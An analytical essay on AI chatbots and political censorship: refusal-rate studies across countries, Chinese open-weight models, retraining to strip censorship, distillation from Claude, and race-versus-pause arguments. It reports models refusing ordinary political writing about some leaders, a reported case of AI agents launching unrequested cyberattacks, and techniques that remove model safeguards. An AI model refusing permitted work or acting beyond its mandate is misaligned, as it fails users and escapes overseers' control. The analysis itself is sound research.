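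On average, the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. Without DeepSeek's models, the averages were roughly 34% and 16%. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board found the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only ten places, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27.

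The averages conceal large differences between models. The Board gives these refusal rates for eight of them:

| Model | Freer places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

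Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles III. It refused all five for each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. Anthropic has reported a score of 94% on its own test of political even-handedness (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*), but the model did not treat these leaders even-handedly.

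Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast show that a company can release a useful model without these refusals. However, they also complied most often with requests to justify or joke about violence against leaders. They declined more than 70% of those requests, while the other eight models declined more than 90%. A developer that makes a model less cautious about politics may have to work harder on its misuse safeguards.

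The Board's sample is small and in English only, and the companies have since released newer models. Meta pays for the Board through an independent trust, but Meta's own model did badly in the test, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the results.

### Why the models refused

The Board says it can't determine the cause. It suggests that weaker differences may come from associations in the training data, and that the more consistent refusals probably come from later training. The reasons models give for refusing don't help much in finding the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Turkey's president, saying it wouldn't target any political figure, "regardless of country", although it had written flyers about Trump.

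The opinion questions are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often declined these too, but only 3% of its clear answers about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, compared with all of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude's answers evidently do not reflect Beijing's view of itself, so its refusals look more like caution than propaganda. The models' advice about protests shows the same caution. When they advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for freer places.

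Some of this caution may be reasonable. The flyer request placed the protest in the country concerned, so a model might infer that the user was there too. Someone who hands out a flyer about the king in Bangkok could go to prison. The Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to criticise China, but it didn't test a request that placed the protest in Australia. A model that knew the user was in Brisbane might refuse less often. The limericks are a better test because they involve no protest. Models generally refused them less often than the flyers. Even for a user in Bangkok, a warning about the law would be more useful than a refusal.

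The refusals also follow foreign law only loosely. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, but it wrote all five flyers criticizing Turkey's president, even though Turkey is on the Board's list for punishing such criticism. Taiwan has strong free speech protections, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about its leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other free places. No Taiwanese law explains the difference, but the model may have learned that Taiwan is a delicate subject, an idea Beijing has worked hard to spread.

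### Competition as a possible cause

A critic of the race who wants to show that competition spreads these restrictions would need a case in which a company accepted a foreign government's limits to win business or save time, and those limits then reached users elsewhere. Neither study contains one. Osmonbekov notes that neither study shows Beijing deliberately manipulating the American companies' models. Waight and colleagues write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, though they expect attempts in future.

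The pattern of refusals also doesn't fit a commercial motive well. OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer ChatGPT or Claude in mainland China, so they have few Chinese sales to protect. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five flyers about Cambodia's king, even though Cambodia is a small market. If Google had a policy of pleasing foreign governments, it would presumably also cover Gemini 3 Flash. Fear of legal trouble might still play some part, since the companies tell their users to obey local laws.

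The clearest sign of commercial pressure comes from the Gulf. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was building a ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would fit the country's political outlook and speech restrictions. One source said the Emirates wanted it to follow the monarchy's political line, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. OpenAI was adapting an existing model to avoid the cost of training a new one.

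In this case a company does seem willing to accept a government's limits for a customer, but in a separate product for one country. The global ChatGPT would remain available in the Emirates, adapted to local law, with a notice when content breaks the rules. The notice would be more honest than the unexplained refusals the Board found, and the restrictions would apply only in the Emirates. If they later appeared in ChatGPT's answers to users in other countries, the argument about competition would be much stronger.

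Competition could also affect models indirectly, through the choice of training data. Developers want huge amounts of cheap text. Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets often leave their articles free to read because they don't depend on subscribers, while independent newspapers put theirs behind paywalls. The New York Times is suing to keep its articles out of training data. A company in a hurry may take the free text and skip checking it in dozens of languages. This is plausible, but neither study compared hurried companies with careful ones, and free text would be attractive even without a rival in China.

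Slowing down would not remove state media from the web, though it might give companies more time to deal with it. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School who worked on neither study, suggested to Tang that developers should avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices, and should test their models in several languages. Discounting the copies is hard. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, yet millions of pages with state wording remained, probably because most of them copy only part of an article. Testing in several languages is easier, and a company could do it before every release, even in a race.

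## Chinese open-weight models used abroad

American models pick up foreign speech restrictions indirectly, through text on the web, but a company that builds on a Chinese open-weight model gets China's restrictions directly, in the parameters (also called weights) it downloads. The most prominent of these Chinese models in 2026 is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July. When Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, K3 became the largest open-weight language model available, with about 2.8 trillion parameters. By then, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen family had spread widely.

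### Why Chinese developers give their models away

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights helps with this problem because cloud companies with plenty of chips can run K3 for their own customers. According to the magazine, American export controls don't fully explain why Chinese labs publish weights, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said a chip shortage makes the strategy more attractive.

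Releasing a model's weights also draws attention to it. According to the blog Interconnected, Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, and so few people took an interest that it opened the later ones. Open weights also appeal to some customers who would never send their data to a Chinese company but are willing to run its model on their own machines. The Chinese government approves of openness too, and Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai that July.

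Chinese models are also cheap. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 $0.87. Moonshot's president says scarce chips forced the company to focus on efficiency. Competition probably also keeps prices down, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can usually sell access to it, so the developer can't charge much more than they do.

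K3's licence is meant to change that. Companies can use the model internally for free, but a cloud provider with annual revenue above $20 million must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs more tokens for the same job. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. But a year later, a cofounder of a company that measures AI use in businesses told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the American cost.

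### How many people use them

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American models 723 million times. A year earlier, American models led by 177 million to 97 million. Qwen accounts for about four fifths of the Chinese total.

These totals are a poor guide to the number of users. Automated software may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download K3 once and run it for its whole staff. About three quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The totals also cover the whole world, including China.

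Developers make derived models by training an existing model further. A derived model can carry Chinese restrictions under another name, so the figures for derived models are more useful for judging leakage. Chinese models were the starting point for 70% of new derived models in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. In January 2026, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the tokens processed by the leading open-weight models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That figure excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT.

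Many researchers have also chosen Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that used a single family of models. Qwen appeared in 22% of them and Llama in 8.6%, and Chinese models made up 60.5% of all open-weight use.

Evidence on business use is more anecdotal. Gordon reports that the American programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6. Thinking Machines, an American AI lab, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its open-weight model, Inkling.

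### How a restriction travels

Suppose a company in Kenya wants to build a homework app on a Qwen model.

1. The company downloads the model and gets everything Alibaba taught it in post-training, but not the external filters on Alibaba's servers.
2. It trains the model further on a few thousand school exercises. None of them concern Chinese politics, so the model's political habits mostly survive.
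3. It tests the app on mathematics and grammar, and perhaps checks that it is safe for children.
4. It sells the app under its own name. A pupil who asks about Taiwan may get Beijing's position in a confident paragraph, with nothing to show that a Chinese company trained the model.

Nobody at the Kenyan company decided to spread Beijing's views. In Alibaba's own app, a filter might have blocked the question, and the pupil would then at least have known that something was missing.

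A cloud provider may not catch the problem either. Just Security notes that Microsoft offers Chinese open-weight models but warns customers that these "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", which leaves the testing to the customers.

A company that tests a model on political subjects can still get the wrong impression if it tests in only one script. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) cites benchmark results in which K3 passed all ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional characters but only one of the ten in Simplified. A developer in Taipei could reasonably conclude that K3 was fine, while a developer in Singapore, where people write Simplified, would see nearly the opposite.

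Restrictions can also spread between models without anyone copying the parameters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research showing that DeepSeek-R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. What Inkling learned from Kimi depends on what Thinking Machines asked Kimi. If the questions were all about programming, Inkling probably didn't learn anything political.

The amount of leakage therefore depends on what people use the models for. A model that sorts delivery orders will rarely need to mention Tiananmen Square, so most of DoorDash's use is harmless in this respect. Tutors, search engines, translation tools and news summaries are more likely to deal with politically sensitive subjects. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, so the affected subjects aren't limited to China. Just Security warns that Beijing's version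 of history could become "the global default". That could happen only if companies used these models widely in products such as tutors and search engines and did nothing to correct them.

### What retraining removes

In February 2025, Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove its censorship. According to *R1dacted*, Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored topics and prepared 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity AI's *R1 1776* reports that the company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, using human raters and AI judges, and that the model kept its ability in mathematics and reasoning.

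Perplexity had an interest in reporting success, but outside researchers largely confirmed its claim. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues examined a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. The uncompressed version no longer refused the political topics they checked, but a compressed version, which stores each parameter less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, still refused ten groups of them. Perplexity was using the compressed version in its service.

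One possible reason is that retraining changes many parameters only slightly, so rounding them can undo some of those changes. Whatever the cause, a company has to test the exact version it sells. Compression is common because it saves money, so the same problem could easily affect other retrained models.

Other developers have tried to remove R1's censorship by editing or deleting the parameters most closely associated with it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that the edited models answered sensitive questions and did nearly as well as before on standard tests. It concludes that the censorship can be removed but is not a "thin detachable mask".

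Removing a model's refusals may not remove its slant, however. Hobbyists publish many "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, which are modified only to refuse less. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* found that such versions still answered questions about Taiwan differently in Simplified and Traditional characters. A user who gets an answer to every question from an "uncensored" model might wrongly assume the answers are neutral.

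Some companies can afford to retrain a model. Perplexity's forty thousand prompts were a small dataset by AI standards, and the company had a good reason to pay for the work because people ask a search engine about politics. A small business has less reason to retrain a model and less money to do it. K3 would be especially hard to retrain because its files take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single AI chip. But not every company has to do the work itself, since Perplexity published R1 1776 for anyone to use instead of the original. Leakage through downloaded models is therefore fairly cheap to reduce if somebody makes a good corrected version and others choose it.

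### Strict about politics, lax about danger

Chinese models' misuse safeguards are much weaker than their political restrictions. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests, and it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones.

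A model trained to avoid Tiananmen may still help with hacking, because models learn what to refuse largely from examples, and examples about Tiananmen teach them very little about computer security. Malicious hacking requests are also harder to recognise. A question about Tiananmen nearly always contains a telltale word or date, whereas an attacker and a defender may both ask a model to find out whether a flaw in a program is exploitable. GLM-5.2's results fit this explanation, since it refused when the request made the malicious purpose clear.

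Chinese companies also face more pressure over political answers, which can get a chatbot taken down, than over attacks that foreigners carry out with downloaded models. They therefore have less incentive to prevent those attacks.

A high refusal rate can therefore make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would help with information operations, meaning organised attempts to manipulate opinion. The Chinese models helped less often than most Western ones. To find out why, the paper also tried 50 well-supported claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. It concluded that political censorship explained part of the refusals by models from two Chinese labs. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with harmless ones (70%).

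Open weights also make misuse safeguards easy to remove. The techniques that remove a model's censorship work on other refusals too, as CAISI warns in its report on GLM-5.2. American companies rely partly on external filters, but these would not help with a downloaded model. If Moonshot gave K3 much better safeguards, they would make casual misuse harder but might still not stop a determined criminal.

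### Chinese models trained on American ones

American officials and companies accuse Chinese labs of building their models partly through distillation from American ones. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
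|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, programming, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers and politically safe replies |

Anthropic says that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more accounts.

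Six days after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the accusation and named five other companies. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of these companies' methods. They were more cautious about Beijing, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out.

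None of the six companies answered the outlet's requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations an attack on China's AI development. In the fullest official reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce says that the accusations lack evidence and amount to a double standard, because many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry also notes how soon Chinese models follow American ones, presumably to suggest there was no time to copy them.

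The ministry has a point about American companies, as Inkling shows, though using an open-weight model's outputs is different from opening thousands of fake accounts. Its argument about timing is weaker. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and had to withdraw it for part of that month, so Moonshot had only a few weeks to use it before launching K3. That is surely too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, but it could be enough for some post-training. The agencies say Moonshot used the Fable data in post-training, according to Caixin Global (2026). Moonshot could also have been learning from older Claude models for much longer.

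The accusers hold the account records, so outsiders mostly have to take their word for what happened. Still, several companies and agencies have made accusations, some of them very specific, so large-scale distillation probably took place. The claim that it is the core of Chinese AI development is harder to accept, since distillation doesn't explain the efficient designs that Chinese labs have published.

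### What distillation can carry over

A model trained on another's outputs learns from whatever examples its developer collects. The labs Anthropic accused mostly collected examples of reasoning and programming, so distillation would have improved those abilities. K3 is much weaker at hacking than at general tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a lab that copied Claude would get few examples of hacking. This fits the accusation but doesn't prove it, because a lab with few chips might fall behind on the hardest hacking tasks anyway.

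Claude's caution would carry over less easily. A lab that wants useful training examples has no reason to keep the refusals, and Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to retain its safeguards. In an April 2026 memo, the White House also warned that distillation can remove guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

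A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its political values if those answers cover politics, as happened when other models picked up R1's censorship. A Chinese lab that trained a model on Claude's answers about Taiwan would then have to train those views out. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude directly for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from those topics. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to help meet the Chinese government's political requirements.

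### Proposals to test, restrict or compete

A former State Department official argues in Just Security that CAISI should test Chinese models regularly and publish the results, which he thinks would cost about $60 million a year. The government could then turn the tests into standards that cloud companies and large buyers would adopt. CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held back the results for months.

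This proposal assumes that leakage continues largely because buyers don't know about it. That is plausible for a company making a homework app, but a company that wants cheap code may not care about the results. The tests would also have to cover several languages, both Chinese scripts, and the compressed versions of the models that people use. Since Washington is competing with Beijing, foreign buyers would have more reason to trust joint tests, such as the British and American test of K3, than American tests alone.

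Others would go further and restrict the models. As of mid-October 2026, the United States had no general ban, but Congress was considering two narrower measures, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Department of Defense to avoid models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others, along with any model substantially derived from them.

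The rule on derived models assumes that retraining can't make a Chinese model trustworthy, or that the government can't tell when it has. The rule would presumably cover R1 1776, although Perplexity made that model specifically to remove censorship. The compressed version shows that the worry has some basis. But if the rule treats a corrected model the same as the original, a company that sells to the military has no reason to correct one.

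A broader ban would be hard to enforce because nobody can recall a published model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls still work at certain chokepoints. Cloud companies might be one of them. Interconnected explains that courts might treat a free download as an exchange of information, which the government can't easily prohibit. But K3's licence requires cloud companies to sign a contract with Moonshot, and the government has clearer powers to block contracts. Banning individual developers could also be endless. Gul (2026) describes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* how the Chinese food delivery company Meituan released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 and was among the top three on OpenRouter by the end of the month.

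Even a successful American ban would not help the pupil in Kenya. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* warns that restrictions could protect American companies at home while giving up users abroad.

Some restrictions target future Chinese models instead. In November the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by using data centres in other countries. According to Zhou, Anthropic has added defences that it says cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers can extract by 90% to 99%, though they also disadvantage legitimate customers somewhat. The September advisory suggested secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers, which The Next Web criticises because a wrongly suspected customer would never know. These measures could reduce future leakage by making Chinese models less attractive,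 but they wouldn't change the models' answers about Taiwan.

The remaining option is to offer better open-weight models. The Trump administration supports open-weight models but condemns covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In October the American start-up Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released an open-weight model called Beam. This option assumes only that people choose Chinese models for price and quality and would switch for a better offer. It doesn't require proof that leakage is serious. Lambert and Brand's figures give this assumption some support. Six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age.

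Choosing an American model doesn't guarantee answers free of Beijing's views. Some of Inkling's training data came from Kimi, a Chinese model, so a company that chose Inkling to avoid those views would still need to test its answers about Taiwan in both simplified and traditional Chinese.

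## Whether political control is a reason to race or to slow down

The race argument assumes that caution slows a country down, so a country can be only as cautious as its lead allows. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns that assumption into a small mathematical model. We can use the model to see where China and censorship would matter, though it mentions neither.

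### How the race model works

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has an ability, *c*, and chooses how much care to take, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Taking more care therefore makes a team's AI safer but reduces the team's chance of winning.

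A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's abilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can still finish first by taking fewer precautions, but it has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. The gamble isn't worth taking if

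*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more, and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own ability, or nobody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

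| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The pattern in these figures is informative, though the figures aren't forecasts. More enmity makes a disaster more likely in every row, and so does having more teams. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because they can then only plan for the average case. A team that knows it is weak has a good reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut its precautions to stay in front.

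More teams don't always make a race more dangerous. If ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, adding teams makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

In the real race, developers can judge roughly where they stand from public benchmarks, though companies keep some of their best models private. The teams are companies as well as countries, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be racing one another if China dropped out.

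### How political control changes the race

Political control can affect this model in two ways. If censorship lowers a rival's ability, Δ increases and the leader can be more cautious. If political control makes people dread the rival's victory, *e* increases, which partly offsets that effect.

Suppose that without political control the lead would be 0.2 and enmity 0.5, so the leader's safety would be 0.4. If political control widens the lead to 0.3 and raises enmity to 0.75, safety stays at 0.4. If it raises enmity to 1 instead, safety falls to 0.3, and the leader takes more risks than it would against a freer and more capable rival.

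When the teams know one another's abilities, though, only the second team's enmity matters, because that team decides whether to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their model doesn't show this. While the United States leads, how cautious it can be depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory. Americans' fear of Chinese rule would matter directly only if China took the lead or neither side knew who was ahead.

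American fears can still matter through the policies they lead to. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Chip controls do nearly the opposite. They widen the American lead but probably also make the Chinese government more hostile, so their net effect on safety could be positive or negative.

A hostile follower might also try to interfere with the leader, whereas in the race model a team that falls behind can only take more risks with its own AI. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became lasting.

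### What a pause would do to the lead

The model also leaves out time, so it can't show how long a country could pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader is eight months ahead of its rival and pauses for six months. If the rival continues at full speed, the lead shrinks to two months. But the rival may slow down too, because it has less new work to copy. At half speed, it gains only three months, which leaves the leader five months ahead.

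Now suppose censorship accounted for three of the original eight months, and the rival lifts it when the pause begins. The leader's real advantage is then only five months.

| Months of lead after a six-month pause | Follower at full speed | Follower at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of the lead stay in place | 2 | 5 |
| Rival lifts censorship worth three months | −1 | 2 |

In general, the remaining lead is *L* − *C* − *rP*, where *L* is the original lead, *C* the part the rival can remove, *r* the rival's speed and *P* the length of the pause. The country in the example could pause for eight months before losing its lead if the rival moves at full speed, or 16 months if it moves at half speed. If the rival lifts its censorship, those limits fall to five and ten months.

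The example makes some assumptions that favor each side. A follower eight months behind can still learn from eight months of existing work, so it might not slow down until it had nearly caught up. On the other hand, lifting censorship would take time to have any effect, especially if the company had to repeat its pretraining. Three months is also probably far too much to attribute to censorship, given how well Chinese models do at mathematics and programming.

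Still, a larger lead leaves more room for caution today, and how long that room lasts depends on what caused the lead. If the lead comes from censorship, Beijing can end it by loosening its rules, as it has done before. Washington has more control over a lead that comes from chips, but it can also give that lead away. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes how Donald Trump decided in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip.

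### Slowing down without losing the lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to slow down but also thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely harmful. In a January 2026 essay, he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

By September, Amodei had two new reasons for slowing down, which he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, so progress had sped up. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

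His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic has committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

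But Bauschard explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Communist Party. In the worked example, that allows a slowdown of at most eight months if the follower continues at full speed, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. His plan therefore depends on China slowing down too, either by agreement or because circumstances force it to, which helps explain why he also wants tighter chip controls. In December he argued that the United States should pause only if China does too, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). This fits his September essay, in which slowing down doesn't mean halting model training.

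Others argue for staying ahead without asking for a slowdown. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted in Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome*, wants to stop a "much darker Chinese vision" from displacing the American way of life. Panickssery replies that China isn't going to invade and topple the United States.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a lead in AI and military domination. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, trained engineers and organised armed forces before it has an army of drones. The lead also has to be large and lasting enough to defeat the other side's defences. And if AI does become powerful enough to make these requirements unimportant, Bauschard questions the assumption that a government would still control it.

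Another objection is that trying to stay ahead makes conflict more likely. Current Affairs compares Amodei's earlier proposal for an "entente" of democracies to the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Chinese technology commentator, Xiang Ligang, who complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Both points are fair, but Amodei could answer that countries have often negotiated arms limits with rivals they were also trying to outdo.

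Amodei's position depends on premise 3, that a rival's lead would be worse than ours, and on AI that its owners can control. Political control of chatbots gives his position little support. His main example is AI-driven drones, which would be just as dangerous if DeepSeek answered every question about Tiananmen Square honestly. Censorship shows how the Party uses the power it already has, which is a reason to worry about giving it more. But the extra power would have to come from leading in AI.

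### How much time safety rules cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and that it matters who wins. He argues that the safety rules under discussion would cost too little to affect the result.

The bills he considers, such as California's SB 53, would require large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. He estimates that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the lower estimate of GPT-6's training cost. People at AI companies told him that the true cost, including delays and extra complexity, might be ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for the next round of rules. With the total at 2%, an American company that could have trained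 a model ten times as large as China's best could train one 9.8 times as large.

Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in computing power amounts to a lead of one to two years. By that estimate, the drop from a tenfold to a 9.8-fold advantage shortens the lead by about three to six days. Rules would have to raise training costs by 10% to 21% to set the United States back a month.

Chip sales could matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if the US government allowed sales of advanced chips, about twice as much. A lasting fall in this ratio from 31 to 2 would equal 14 to 29 months on Alexander's scale. He therefore finds it odd that David Sacks, then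 a White House adviser on AI, opposed safety rules because of the race but wanted looser chip controls.

Safety rules might even help the United States. SB 53 makes companies describe how they protect their models from theft, and those protections would keep out Chinese spies as well as other thieves. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of these points but argues that compliance slows a company by much more than its share of the budget. Facebook's legal department, for example, has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but slows the business by far more than that. The comparison is a little unfair, because lawyers deal with nearly everything Facebook does, and Alexander's figure of 1% already includes an allowance for delay. But he based that allowance on informal conversations, and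 rules tend to accumulate. If the first country to build self-improving AI wins permanently, even a small delay could matter.

Alexander can accept all three premises, but his argument depends on safety rules staying light and the American lead staying large. The size of the lead is already in doubt, since it measured well under a year in 2026. His argument also can't justify the slowdown Amodei wants, which would last much longer than six days. Alexander points out that most people who want to pause AI completely want China to pause too.

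### Whether there is one race to lose

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, doubts there is a single race to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, he describes separate contests over the best models, computing power, technical standards and the use of AI in machines and armies. An advantage in one doesn't automatically carry over to another. The United States controls about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, but Kahl thinks China could still lead in spreading cheap AI around the world and putting it into factories. He expects an uneven balance between two AI powers that compete for a long time and have to manage shared risks.

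In an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security and another to bring it into the economy. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, conclude that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running. Alexander makes a similar argument about ordinary technologies in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He points out that Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but his head start gave America no lasting power over other countries, and every developed country now has electricity.

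But AI may not be an ordinary technology. If it can do research, a country with better AI might soon have better drones, factories and chips as well, and Kahl's separate contests would merge. Amodei thinks AI has already begun to improve itself. Even then, the leader might not stay ahead. A reader of *Contra Scott* argues that a lab could be a million times ahead in ability but only a few months ahead in time. A rival that starts later but improves faster could overtake it, unless the leader uses those months to block others, for instance by buying up chips.

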